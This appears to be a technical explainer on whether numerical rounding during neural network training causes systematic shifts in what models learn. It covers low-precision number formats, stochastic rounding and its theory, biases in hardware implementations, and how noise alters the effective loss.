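# Whether numerical noise during training systematically changes what a model learns

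## Where rounding enters training, and what would count as a systematic shift

Training a neural network means repeatedly making small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The computer stores each value in a fixed number of binary digits (bits), so it has to round the result of nearly every calculation. These rounding errors are collectively called numerical noise. In 2017, deep learning still normally used 32 bits per value. Chip makers and laboratories have since moved much of the work to 16, 8 and lately 4 bits, because shorter numbers take up less memory and chips multiply them faster. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a language model with 12 billion weights that the company trained on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), with most of the multiplications in a 4-bit format.

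Rounding adds noise to training, but it is less clear whether rounding also shifts the average result, and whether it can do so even when the individual errors average to zero.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of examples, which for a language model are stretches of text. In the forward pass, the computer sends the batch through the network layer by layer. Most layers multiply a matrix of activations (the previous layer's outputs) by a matrix of weights. The pass ends by computing the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's predictions were from the text that followed. The backward pass works from the loss back to the first layer and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. The optimiser, the rule for updating weights, then moves each weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss.

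Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It subtracts η·m/√v from the weight, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Rounding can happen to the inputs of the matrix multiplications, to the sums, to the optimiser's running averages and to the stored weights. NVIDIA's recipe uses different precision in different places. A linear layer, which only multiplies by a weight matrix, needs three multiplications per training step. One is in the forward pass, and two are in the backward pass to get the gradients for the layer's inputs and weights. In most linear layers, the chip rounds the inputs of all three multiplications to 4 bits, adds the products in 32 bits and outputs the result in 16 or 32 bits. About a sixth of the linear layers stay in 16 bits, and attention and normalisation use 16 or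 32 bits. When several graphics processors (GPUs) share a multiplication, they add their partial results in 16 bits. The running averages and stored weights are kept in 32 bits.

Other recipes round more kinds of numbers. In *SWALP*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers with 8 bits for activations, backward-pass error signals, gradients, the optimiser's memory and weights. The term "8-bit training" is therefore vague unless it is clear which numbers have 8 bits.

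### Number formats

A floating-point number is written in base-two scientific notation as ±1.f × 2^e, where f is the fraction and e is the exponent. BF16, a 16-bit format from Google, has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. The leading 1 isn't stored because ordinary numbers always have it.

BF16's seven fraction bits divide the interval from 1 to 2 into 128 steps, so the spacing just above 1 is 2^-7, or about 0.0078. The interval from ½ to 1 is half as long and also has 128 steps, so the spacing just below 1 is 2^-8. The spacing doubles at every power of two. For example, Higham (2020), in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, lists 65280, 65536 and 66048 as consecutive BF16 numbers, with gaps of 256 and 512.

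The usual rule, round-to-nearest, stores the closest representable number. In BF16, 1.003 becomes 1 and 1.005 becomes 1.0078. For a number x within the format's normal range, the computer stores x(1 + ε), where ε is the relative error and |ε| never exceeds the unit roundoff u. For BF16, u is 2^-8, or about 0.4%, which gives about three decimal digits of precision. For FP32, the 32-bit format, u is 2^-24.

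The 8-bit format, FP8, comes in two versions. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommended E4M3 (4 exponent bits, 3 fraction bits) for weights and activations, and E5M2 for gradients. Both have such a narrow range that software first multiplies a whole array by a scaling factor to make it fit. With 4 bits, only eight magnitudes remain (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so each small block of neighbouring numbers has its own scaling factor. This factor must be a power of two in MXFP4 but can fall between powers of two in NVFP4.

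If the largest number in a block is 0.6, MXFP4 sets the scale to 0.125, which turns 0.6 into 4.8. That rounds to 4, so the stored value is 0.5. NVFP4 can use a scale near 0.1, which turns 0.6 into about 6, so the stored value is almost exactly 0.6. A value of 0.02 in the same block becomes zero in both formats. The finer scale takes only slightly more storage. *Golden Ruler* (2026) reports 4.25 bits per number for MXFP4 and 4.5 for NVFP4.

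*Hawkeye* (2026) sets out the bit layouts of the wider formats, and Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, the unit roundoffs.

| Format | Sign, exponent, fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | Unit roundoff | Largest value | Shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 2^-23 | 2^-24 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | none |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 2^-10 | 2^-11 | 65,504 | none |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 2^-7 | 2^-8 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | none |
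| FP8 E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 2^-3 | 2^-4 | 448 | usually one per array |
| FP8 E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 2^-2 | 2^-3 | 57,344 | usually one per array |
| MXFP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 2^-1 before scaling | 2^-2 | 6 × scale | power of two, per 32 numbers |
| NVFP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 2^-1 before scaling | 2^-2 | 6 × scales | E4M3, per 16 numbers; FP32, per array |

### Sums that depend on their order

In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), but with rounding the two can differ. For example, adding 1 + 0.003 + 0.003 from left to right in BF16 gives 1, because each addition produces 1.003, which rounds to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds to 1.0078. The discrepancy is worse when large numbers cancel. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives the example of 10^30, −10^30 and 1, which add up to 1 if the two large numbers are added first, but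 to 0 if the 1 is first added to −10^30 and lost to rounding.

A training step computes sums in many places, including matrix multiplications, normalisation, the loss and the gradients (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial sums in a pattern that varies with the hardware. Software also picks different patterns for different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs. In some programs the order depends on which thread finishes first, so two runs of the same program on the same machine can differ in the last digits.

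The consequences depend on the format. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-weight model on four GPUs instead of two and changed nothing else. This changed 18 times as many next-token predictions in MXFP4 as in BF16. The rounding that follows the sums inside the 4-bit multiplications is a likelier explanation than the sums themselves. A last-digit change can carry a value across the midpoint between two 4-bit numbers, and the stored value then changes by the full gap between them. The sums are probably not the main cause because products of 4-bit numbers are short, and during 200 steps of training FP32 had enough digits to add them exactly, in any order, for 99.2% of the outputs.

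### Master weights

Suppose a weight is 1 and the optimiser wants to add 0.001. In BF16 the result rounds back to 1, so repeating the update never changes the weight. Narang, Diamos and colleagues avoided this in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) by keeping master weights, an FP32 copy that receives the updates. The computer makes a fresh 16-bit copy from the master weights for each forward and backward pass. After four updates of 0.001, the master weight is 1.004, which is past the midpoint between 1 and the next BF16 value, so the BF16 copy becomes 1.0078. In a Mandarin speech model that Narang and colleagues trained with FP16, removing the FP32 copy reduced accuracy by 80% in relative terms.

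Master weights protect the updates. They do nothing about rounding in the passes themselves. If Q(w) is the rounded copy of the weights w, one step of plain gradient descent is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇f(Q(wₜ)),

where ∇f is the gradient of the loss f. The computer takes the gradient at Q(w) and applies it to w, which is a slightly different point.

### Stating the question

Fix a training recipe, meaning the network, the data, the schedule and the optimiser, and choose some quantity M to measure at the end. Train many times in the low-precision format and many times in a more precise one, each time with a new random seed (the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data). Rounding causes a systematic shift in M if

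E[M in low precision] − E[M in high precision] ≠ 0,

where E is the average over all the runs one could make. If the low-precision runs only scatter more widely around the same average, there is no systematic shift in M, however different two of them may look.

A shift need not be harmful. Narang and colleagues found in their speech experiments that models with 16-bit storage made 5 to 10% fewer errors than the FP32 baselines, and they suggest that the format may act as a regulariser, keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. They reported only one run per setting, so the difference could also be due to chance.

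Looking at each comparison separately can also hide a systematic shift. Micikevicius and colleagues trained 13 image classifiers in 16-bit formats and again in simulated FP8. They judged all but one of the FP8 results to be within run-to-run variation, which is fair for each model on its own, since most of the gaps are a few tenths of a percentage point or less. But FP8 accuracy was lower for 12 of the 13 models. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, FP8 would do worse on at least 12 models less than 0.2% of the time. The pattern looks like a small systematic shift in accuracy, but it can't be used to identify the mechanism.

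### Bias at the source, bias from a later step, and divergence

Some rounding errors are biased in one direction as soon as they occur. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding many copies of π, each rounded to four digits. Round-to-nearest always gives 3.142, which is about 0.0004 too high, so after a thousand additions the total is off by about 0.4. Stochastic rounding avoids this bias by picking 3.141 or 3.142 at random, with probabilities that make the average exactly π.

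Round-to-nearest is never zero-mean for a given input, because the same input always produces the same error. People who model its errors as zero-mean noise assume that the errors average out across varied inputs. Shi considers this plausible when the low-order digits vary as if at random, but notes that it fails on structured inputs such as arrays of identical values, where the same error repeats.

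An error can also average to zero where it arises and still cause a bias, because of what the computer does with it afterwards. Let the true gradient be 3 and let rounding turn it into 2.5 or 3.5 with equal probability. The average is still 3. Adam, however, also averages the squares, and those are 6.25 and 12.25, with an average of 9.25 where the exact value is 9. In general an error ξ with mean zero and variance σ² gives

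E[(g + ξ)²] = g² + σ².

The extra σ² is always positive, so it raises the denominator in Adam's update and tends to shorten the steps, even though the rounding errors average to zero. Any curved function of a noisy number can have a similar effect.

Training amplifies small differences, so two runs that differ only in the last digit of one number can end far apart. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to vastly different final models. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that runs with the same configuration, differing only in effects as small as the order in which numbers are added, end at meaningfully different models. This random divergence is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reproduce a result, but it isn't evidence of a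 systematic shift, because the final models may be spread around the same average as they would be without the noise.

The choice of M also matters, because a shift can show up in the weights, the loss, the facts a model has learned or its behaviour, and one of these can change without another changing. If a network's output depends only on the product of two weights, changing them from 2 and 3 to 3 and 2 affects neither loss nor behaviour. Overall loss could also stay the same while a model got worse on a few rare facts and better on common text. NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model shows a milder mismatch. Its loss ended slightly more than 1.5% above that of an FP8 run, but it scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% against 62.62%). It scored lower on coding tasks (56.67% against 59.52%). NVIDIA suspects this gap may be noise in the evaluation, but one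 run per format is not enough to tell.

### Why zero-mean noise can look harmless

There is a case in which zero-mean errors leave the average path of the weights exactly where it was. Let the loss be quadratic in a single weight, f(w) = ½a(w − θ)², with its minimum at θ. The gradient is a(w − θ). Add to it an error ξ that has mean zero and the same variance σ² at every step, and use plain gradient descent:

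wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η[a(wₜ − θ) + ξₜ].

Averaging both sides removes the error term:

E[wₜ₊₁] − θ = (1 − ηa)(E[wₜ] − θ).

The average weight follows the same recursion as the weight without noise. With a = 1, θ = 0, η = 0.1 and a start at w = 1, the weight without noise goes from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. If the noise ξ is +1 or −1 with equal probability at each step, the first step gives 0.8 or 1.0, which average 0.9. The second gives 0.62, 0.82, 0.8 or 1.0, which average 0.81. Zero-mean errors in the stored copy of the weight also cancel on average, because the gradient of a quadratic is linear.

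The weight never settles, however, and its variance approaches ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)), about 0.053 in the example. Since the loss curves upwards on both sides of θ, this fluctuation keeps the average loss about 0.026 above the minimum. Even here, then, measuring the loss would reveal a systematic shift that measuring the average weight would miss.

Averaging the weights over time removes the jitter as well. For quadratic losses Yang and colleagues' *SWALP* proves that if the computer rounds its stored weights without bias and averages them in higher precision, the average w̄ after T steps satisfies

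E‖w̄ − θ‖² ≤ ‖w₀ − θ‖²/(η²μ²T²) + c(η²σ² + δ²d/4)/(η²μ²T).

Here w₀ is the starting point, δ the spacing between the values a stored weight can take, d the number of weights, μ a lower bound on the curvature, σ² a bound on the variance of the gradient noise, and c the number of steps between averaged weights. The spacing appears only in a term that shrinks as T grows. Coarse rounding therefore slows convergence, but with enough steps the average comes arbitrarily close to the exact optimum, even if no single stored weight can.

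All of this assumes that the gradient is linear in the weights and the update is linear in the gradient. Neither holds when Adam trains a neural network, because the loss is not quadratic and Adam divides by √v. Even for plain gradient descent, *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) shows that if the loss is smooth and convex but not quadratic, zero-mean noise with a constant step size makes the weights settle around an average that generally differs from the optimum by an amount proportional to the step size.

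## How unbiased rounding works and what is proved about it

The previous section assumed errors with mean zero and followed what they do to a weight. Stochastic rounding is the standard way to produce such errors. Let x₋ and x₊ be the representable numbers just below and just above x. Stochastic rounding stores

Q(x) = x₊ with probability p = (x − x₋)/(x₊ − x₋), and x₋ with probability 1 − p.

The closer x lies to its upper neighbour, the more often the computer rounds up. In BF16, 1.003 lies between 1 and 1.0078, so it becomes 1.0078 about 38% of the time and 1 otherwise. The proof that the errors average to zero takes two lines:

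E[Q(x)] = (1 − p)x₋ + p x₊ = x₋ + p(x₊ − x₋)
= x₋ + (x − x₋) = x.

The variance of the stored value is

E[(Q(x) − x)²] = (x − x₋)(x₊ − x).

The variance of the rounded value is zero when x is representable and largest when x lies halfway between its two representable neighbours, where it equals a quarter of the squared spacing between them. Xia, Anthonissen and colleagues (2020) prove this bound in *Improved Stochastic Rounding*.

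Stochastic rounding removes the bias but adds more noise. Round-to-nearest is never off by more than half the spacing s, while stochastic rounding can be off by almost all of it. If x is uniformly distributed between its neighbours, the mean squared error is s²/6 with stochastic rounding and s²/12 with round-to-nearest. 4-bit training recipes therefore tend to use stochastic rounding only for gradients and round-to-nearest in the forward pass, as El Arar and colleagues report. Xia and colleagues look for a compromise by choosing rounding probabilities that allow some bias to reduce the variance.

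### Adding 0.001 a thousand times

The BF16 weight from the previous section starts at 1.0 and receives an update of 0.001 at every step, with no master weights. With round-to-nearest, it stays at 1.0.

With stochastic rounding, each addition moves the weight up by the full spacing of 0.0078125 with probability 0.001/0.0078125 = 0.128. A thousand additions produce 128 moves on average, and 128 × 0.0078125 = 1, so the average final weight is 2.0, which is the exact answer. The number of moves has a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.128 × 0.872), or about 10.6, which makes the standard deviation of the weight about 0.08. (Some runs pass 2.0 before the end. The spacing doubles there, so the weight moves half as often and twice as far, which leaves the average unchanged.)

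A single weight can thus easily end at 1.9 or 2.1. But if 10,000 weights went through this process with independent random numbers, their average would typically be within 0.001 of 2.0. With round-to-nearest, all 10,000 would still be at 1.0, so their average would also be 1.0.

### From the ENIAC to neural networks

*Stochastic rounding* (Croci, Fasi and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to George Forsythe, who proposed "random round-off" at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1949. Huskey had noticed rounding errors accumulating when the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, solved a simple system of differential equations. For a decimal machine, Forsythe proposed adding a random digit at every position about to be dropped and then cutting those positions off, so that the carry determines whether the number is rounded up or down. Current chips do the same with bits instead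 of decimal digits.

In 1951 Barnes and colleagues described a computer that rounded up or down with equal probability, regardless of which neighbour was closer. This made the circuits simpler, but it is biased. In BF16, it would round 1.003 to 1.0039 on average. Stochastic rounding is still used in simulations of physical systems. El Arar and colleagues cite 100-year climate simulations by Kimpson and colleagues in which 16-bit round-to-nearest introduced a systematic bias, while stochastic rounding gave results close to those with 32 and 64 bits.

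Höhfeld and Fahlman applied probabilistic rounding to the weight updates of small neural networks in 1992, which let the networks train with fewer than 8 bits. Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues popularized the method in deep learning with *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015). They used 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced, for the weights, layer outputs, error signals and weight updates, without keeping a higher-precision master copy of the weights. They computed each sum of products at full precision and rounded only the result.

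The first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and learned to recognise handwritten digits. With 14 of the 16 bits after the binary point, both rounding rules matched ordinary 32-bit training, which had a test error of 1.4%. With fewer fraction bits, round-to-nearest rounded most updates to zero and learning suffered, whereas stochastic rounding still worked with 8 fraction bits but failed below that. In a convolutional network for the same task, training with round-to-nearest did not converge. Stochastic rounding reached a test error of 0.83% with 14 fraction bits for the weights and 0.90% with 12, compared with 0.77% for 32-bit training.

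### Why the error grows with the square root

The example of the thousand additions generalises to any long sum. Let eᵢ be the error of the i-th rounding, and suppose the spacing s stays the same throughout. With round-to-nearest each error can be as large as s/2, and all n of them can have the same sign, so the total can reach ns/2. With stochastic rounding, the variance of the total is

E[(e₁ + … + eₙ)²] = Σ E[eᵢ²] + 2 Σ E[eᵢeⱼ], where the second sum runs over all pairs with i < j.

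When the computer makes the error eⱼ, the earlier error eᵢ is already fixed, and eⱼ averages to zero whatever eᵢ was, so the product eᵢeⱼ also averages to zero. The average of the squared total error is therefore the sum of the averages of the n squared errors. Each of these is at most s²/4, so the standard deviation of the total error is at most √n·s/2. For a thousand additions between 1 and 2 in BF16, this bound is 0.12, while the worst-case total error with round-to-nearest is 3.9.

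The argument needs one assumption, which is that each error has mean zero given all the errors before it:

E[eⱼ | e₁, …, eⱼ₋₁] = 0.

This condition is weaker than independence, because the size of an error may still depend on what happened earlier, for example on whether the running total has passed 2. Stochastic rounding always satisfies the condition. Round-to-nearest can violate it, and Croci and colleagues point out that the error can then come close to the worst case.

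In floating point the spacing changes with the size of the number, so the theorems use relative errors. Each operation multiplies the exact result by some factor 1 + δ, and n operations in a row multiply it by a product that one can write as 1 + θ. With unit roundoff u, the bounds are

- round-to-nearest, worst case: |θ| ≤ nu/(1 − nu), provided nu < 1;
- stochastic rounding: |θ| ≤ 2λ√n·u, up to much smaller terms, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2) for any λ > 0.

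The factor of 2 appears because stochastic rounding may pick the farther neighbour. For a million operations in FP32, the worst-case error is about 6%. With stochastic rounding and λ = 3, the error stays below about 0.04% with probability at least 97.8%. In BF16, the worst-case bound is useless by 256 operations, where nu reaches 1.

### Where the guarantee stops

Linear operations preserve the zero mean of the rounding errors. Croci and colleagues give a theorem that if a computer evaluates a sum of products with stochastic rounding, the average result is exact, whatever the order of the additions. Chips that add in different orders still produce different results, but the order can't shift the average of such a sum.

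The product of two rounded numbers is also correct on average if the computer rounds them independently, since E[Q(x)Q(y)] = xy. But the square of a rounded number, as in Adam's denominator, is too large on average by the rounded number's variance, which is (x − x₋)(x₊ − x) for stochastic rounding.

The direction of the resulting bias can depend on the formula, as it does when calculating the variance of a list of numbers. One common method subtracts the mean from every number and adds up the squared differences. Suppose the numbers are 0 and 1, and the computer rounds their mean, 0.5, to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Either way, the squared differences add up to 1 instead of the exact 0.5. The other method adds up the squares of the numbers, then subtracts the square of their sum after dividing it by how many numbers there are. Noise in the sum makes the subtracted term too large on average,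 so the variance comes out too low. *Bounds on non-linear errors for variance computation with stochastic rounding* (2023) gives probabilistic error bounds for both methods. Its proofs have to treat the squared error of the sum separately from the ordinary first-order errors.

Stochastic rounding also loses some properties that programmers may take for granted. It can reverse the order of two numbers that lie between the same neighbouring representable numbers. It can also make the computed value of x/√(x² + y²) exceed 1, which never happens with round-to-nearest.

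### What the theory predicts for training

The bounds above are about single calculations. In training, each rounding error changes the weights, and the changed weights enter every later step. Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, analyse this for a model simple enough to solve. It has two linear layers. The first is random and never changes, and it turns an input into M features z. Training adjusts only the output weights v, by plain gradient descent on fresh random examples. At each step the computer makes two independently rounded copies of the features, z₁ for the forward pass and z₂ for the backward pass. For a single example with target y, the update is

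v ← v − η z₂(z₁ᵀv − y).

The bracket is the prediction error. Because the two roundings are independent, the update averaged over the rounding is exactly −η z(zᵀv − y), the step that exact arithmetic would take. The average weights therefore follow the same path as without rounding. But rounding changes the spread of the weights around that path, which changes the average prediction error, as in the quadratic example of the previous section.

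Wang and Mahoney prove that the average prediction error is the error of exact training plus an extra term from rounding, and they give upper and lower bounds on both that match up to constant factors. Let τ be the training time (the learning rate times the number of steps) and p the number of fraction bits. Two constants, α and β with 1 < β < α, describe how quickly the variance of the inputs and the strength of the signal fall off from one direction of the data to the next. With a constant learning rate, noisy targets, and predictions from the average of the weights over training, the main terms scale as follows:

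- exact arithmetic: M^(−(β−1)) + τ^(−(β−1)/α);
- extra error from forward rounding alone: 4^(−p) τ^((2−β)/α)/M;
- extra error from backward rounding alone: 4^(−p) τ^(1/α)/M.

Compute, the total amount of arithmetic, is proportional to Mτ. In exact arithmetic, the best way to use a fixed compute budget is to balance the two terms in the first line by letting τ grow like M^α. Both terms then shrink like M^(−(β−1)). With τ = M^α, the forward term also shrinks like M^(−(β−1)), so forward rounding increases the error by at most a constant factor and doesn't change how fast it falls with compute. In the backward term, τ^(1/α)/M becomes 1, so that part of the error stops shrinking however wide the model gets. It is then best to use more of the budget for width and less for training time, with τ growing only like M^(α/β), and the error falls more slowly with compute than in exact arithmetic.

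| Rounded features | Error as a function of compute C | With α = 2, β = 1.5 | Extra compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | C^(−(β−1)/(α+1)) | C^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| forward only | C^(−(β−1)/(α+1)) | C^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| backward only | C^(−(β−1)/(α+β)) | C^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| both | C^(−(β−1)/(2α)) | C^(−1/8) | 256 times |

The asymmetry arises because forward and backward errors push the weights in different directions. A forward error changes the prediction, a single number that the update multiplies by the backward features. If those features are exact, the error moves the weights mostly along directions in which the data vary a lot, and later steps correct it quickly. A backward error changes the features that set the direction of the update, and it pushes the weights about equally in all M directions, including many in which the data hardly vary and training corrects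 errors very slowly.

Even with both copies rounded, the error goes to zero as the model and the training time grow, so coarse rounding doesn't set a lower limit on the error. To keep the exponent of exact training, up to a logarithmic factor, precision has to grow with width. With α = 2 and β = 1.5, each doubling of M requires at least a quarter of a bit more in the backward pass and at least half a bit more in total across the two passes.

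These exponents hold for averaged weights. With the final weights, forward rounding does more damage in a wide model. In a simulation that divided five fraction bits between the forward and backward passes, the best split was four forward and one backward for the final weights, and two forward and three backward for the averaged weights.

Low precision can also reduce error for a fixed amount of compute. Wang and Mahoney simulated training with one fraction bit in both passes, used the saved compute for a wider model and longer training, and got a prediction error 9.7% lower than with exact arithmetic. They assumed a simple relationship between the number of bits and the compute each step needs, and did not measure it on a chip. In the same simulations, the error with both copies rounded fell faster than the theorem's rate of C^(−1/8). They attributed the difference to settings outside the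 theorem's conditions.

The model also leaves out most of what happens in a real network. Apart from the two copies of the features, all its arithmetic is exact, including the weights, the sums and the optimiser. Its exponents have no limits, so no number is too large or too small to store. It has no Adam, no nonlinearity and no learning in the first layer. The model rounds the two copies independently, but software can instead reuse one rounded copy in both passes. Then z₁ and z₂ are the same noisy number, and the noise raises the average of its square, which acts as an implicit penalty. When Wang and Mahoney trained a small image classifier and a six-layer transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with one fraction bit, sharing the copy gave a lower loss than independent rounding in both. Compared with no rounding, sharing lowered the loss of the classifier and raised that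 of the transformer.

In *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, Shin and Park (2026) study the generalisation error, the average gap between the loss on the training examples and the loss on new ones. The weights lie on a grid with fixed spacing, and the computer rounds every update to that grid. For smooth convex losses, exact gradient descent with T steps and n training examples has a gap of at most order T/n. With round-to-nearest, this worsens to order T/√n in the worst case. For 10,000 examples, T/√n is 100 times as large as T/n.

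The reason is that round-to-nearest has a sharp threshold. Replacing one of n training examples changes the average gradient by about 1/n. If the update lies near the midpoint between two grid values, that tiny change can shift the rounded update by a full grid spacing, and can do so again at every step. In Shin and Park's construction, the chance of drawing a dataset that puts the update this close to the midpoint is about 1/√n.

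Stochastic rounding has no such threshold, because a tiny change in the update changes the rounded value only with a correspondingly tiny probability. But it makes the gap depend on the number of weights d, unlike exact gradient descent. If two sets of weights differ very slightly in each of very many coordinates, then after stochastic rounding they agree in most coordinates and differ by a full spacing in a few, which can put them much farther apart. Shin and Park construct a loss for which the gap grows like d^(1/4)/n after a single step, provided d is large enough. Unbiased rounding can therefore shift the average performance on new data even when the loss is convex. But the construction is a worst case, and the analysis assumes exact gradients and no master weights, so it can't be used to predict how large the effect would be in a language model.

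### How real implementations lose the zero mean

The definition of stochastic rounding requires a probability that can be any number between 0 and 1. A chip has only a few random bits to work with, and N bits can produce only 2^N + 1 different probabilities, 0 and 1 included. In *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits*, Fitzgibbon and Felix (2025) show how the obvious method goes wrong. Let t be the position of x between its neighbours, from 0 at the lower to 1 at the upper. The chip draws a whole number k from 0 to 2^N − 1 and rounds up if t + k/2^N is at least 1. The average of k/2^N is slightly less than a half:

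E[k/2^N] = (2^N − 1)/2^(N+1) = ½ − 2^(−(N+1)).

Averaged over all positions t, the chip therefore rounds up too rarely, which gives a bias of −2^(−(N+1)) times the spacing. With two random bits, the bias is −0.125 times the spacing, and Fitzgibbon and Felix measured −0.124 in a simulation.

In the example of the thousand additions, t is 0.128. With two random bits, the largest value of k/2^N is 0.75, and 0.128 + 0.75 is below 1, so the weight stays at 1.0 throughout, just as with round-to-nearest.

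The bias is smaller if the input has few digits. For an input with D more fraction bits than the output format, it is (2^(−D) − 2^(−N))/2 of the spacing as long as N ≤ D, which is zero when N = D. A conversion from BF16 to an 8-bit format with three fraction bits has D = 4, so three random bits give a bias of −1/32. Even this bias affects small updates very unevenly. If an update would increase a weight's magnitude by 1/16 of the spacing, the weight should move with probability 1/16, but with three random bits it never moves. If an update would shrink the magnitude by the same amount, the weight moves with probability 1/8 instead of 1/16. The weights therefore drift towards zero.

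Fitzgibbon and Felix tested this setting on language models whose weights they rounded to 8 bits after every update. In a small model trained on Shakespeare, round-to-nearest lowered the loss at first, but progress then stalled. With the biased form of stochastic rounding, the loss fell and then rose rapidly. Two corrected forms, also with three random bits, reached stable losses. In a larger model with 354 million weights, the final loss was 4.06 with the biased form and 3.14 with either correction, compared with 2.74 in 16 bits. They report only one value for each setting, but a gap of 0.92 between runs that differ only in the rounding rule is large, and the small model showed the same pattern. The remaining gap of 0.40 to the 16-bit model must have another cause, such as the extra noise or training settings not adjusted for 8 bits.

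One of the corrections first rounds x to the nearest number with N extra bits, then applies the method above. This removes the bias on average over evenly spread inputs, but individual inputs can still be biased. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) gives the remaining bias as the difference between x and that intermediate value. Because of this bias, the errors no longer have mean zero given the past, as the square-root bounds require. With two random bits, the position 0.128 rounds to 0.25, so the weight in the example climbs about twice as fast as it should. At 2.0 the spacing doubles and the position drops to 0.064, which rounds to 0, so the weight stops moving.

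Longer calculations need more random bits. Rounding with r random bits leaves a bias of about 2^(−r) of the spacing in each addition. Over n additions, this bias can add up to n·2^(−r) spacings, while the random part of the error grows like √n. The two are comparable when 2^r is about √n, which means r is about ½ log₂ n. El Arar and colleagues recommend about this many bits, or 10 for a sum of a million terms.

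Most of the commercial chips surveyed are well above that. To convert FP32 to FP8, AMD's MI300 uses 20 or 21 random bits and NVIDIA's Blackwell uses up to 16. With 16 bits, the formula above gives a bias of less than a hundred-thousandth of the spacing. Huawei has proposed a design that uses only two random bits when the input is a 16-bit number. It takes its random bits from the last digits of the input, so the errors have mean zero only if those digits are evenly spread. A draft standard for machine-learning number formats, IEEE P3109, defines three versions of stochastic rounding but doesn't specify the number of random bits.

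More random bits don't help with numbers outside the format's range. The largest number in FP8 E4M3, for example, is 448, so 500 has no upper neighbour, and software that clips always stores it as 448. The error is always towards zero and grows with the size of the number. In NVFP4, the largest number in a block can be clipped in this way if the block's scaling factor was rounded down.

Gupta and colleagues had trouble getting their convolutional network to start training because of clipping. They stored the layer outputs as 16-bit fixed-point numbers with 14 fraction bits, which can only represent values from −2 to just under 2. They then moved four of the outputs' fraction bits to the integer part, which widened the range to ±32 and made the spacing between values 16 times coarser.

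The rounding error can also have a nonzero mean for very small numbers. In FP16 the smallest positive number is 2^(−24), and exact stochastic rounding would round a gradient of 2^(−26) up to that number a quarter of the time. According to El Arar and colleagues, Graphcore's chips instead round everything below 2^(−25) to zero, so gradients of that size disappear even with stochastic rounding on.

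## How zero-mean noise changes the loss being minimised

Unbiased rounding can still change where training ends up, because the loss is a curved function of the weights. If an error of +0.1 in a weight raises the loss by more than an error of −0.1 lowers it, the average loss over the two errors is higher than the loss at the exact weight, even though the errors average to zero.

### The half-trace formula

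Take a single weight w, a loss f, and a small error ε with mean zero and variance σ². Close to w,

f(w + ε) ≈ f(w) + f′(w)ε + ½f″(w)ε².

Averaging over ε removes the middle term and turns ε² into σ²:

E[f(w + ε)] ≈ f(w) + ½σ²f″(w).

The second derivative f″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes with w. It is larger at the bottom of a narrow valley than at the bottom of a wide one.

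A network has many weights, so its curvature is a matrix, the Hessian H. The entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. Let S be the covariance matrix of the errors, with their variances on the diagonal. Then

E[L(w + ε)] ≈ L(w) + ½ tr(HS),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the errors are independent, the extra term is ½ Σ Hᵢᵢσᵢ², so each weight contributes its own curvature times the variance of its own error. *Q-PACE* (2026), a method for choosing the precision of each layer, includes a proof that what the formula leaves out is at most a constant times the cube of the size of the noise, as long as the Hessian doesn't change too abruptly.

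The extra term favours flat regions. Suppose two minima both have a loss of 1, but one has a curvature of 1 and the other 100. Noise with variance 0.01 raises the average loss to 1.005 at the flat minimum and to 1.5 at the sharp one.

Noise can even favour one of several solutions that compute exactly the same function. Let the loss be (uv − 1)², which is zero whenever the two weights u and v multiply to 1. Independent errors of variance σ² in both weights raise the average loss at these points to σ²(u² + v²) + σ⁴, which is smallest when u and v are equal. The noise thus favours 1 and 1 over 2 and ½, although the exact output is the same. (If the errors grow in proportion to the weights, as they roughly do in floating point, all these solutions have the same average loss and the preference disappears.)

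### An exact example

The loss f(w) = e^w − w has slope e^w − 1, so its minimum is at 0. Now add Gaussian noise ε with variance σ². For such noise, e^ε averages e^(σ²/2), which gives

E[f(w + ε)] = e^(w + σ²/2) − w.

The slope of this average loss is e^(w + σ²/2) − 1, which is zero at w = −σ²/2. With σ = 0.2, the minimum moves from 0 to −0.02. The half-trace formula puts it at −0.0198.

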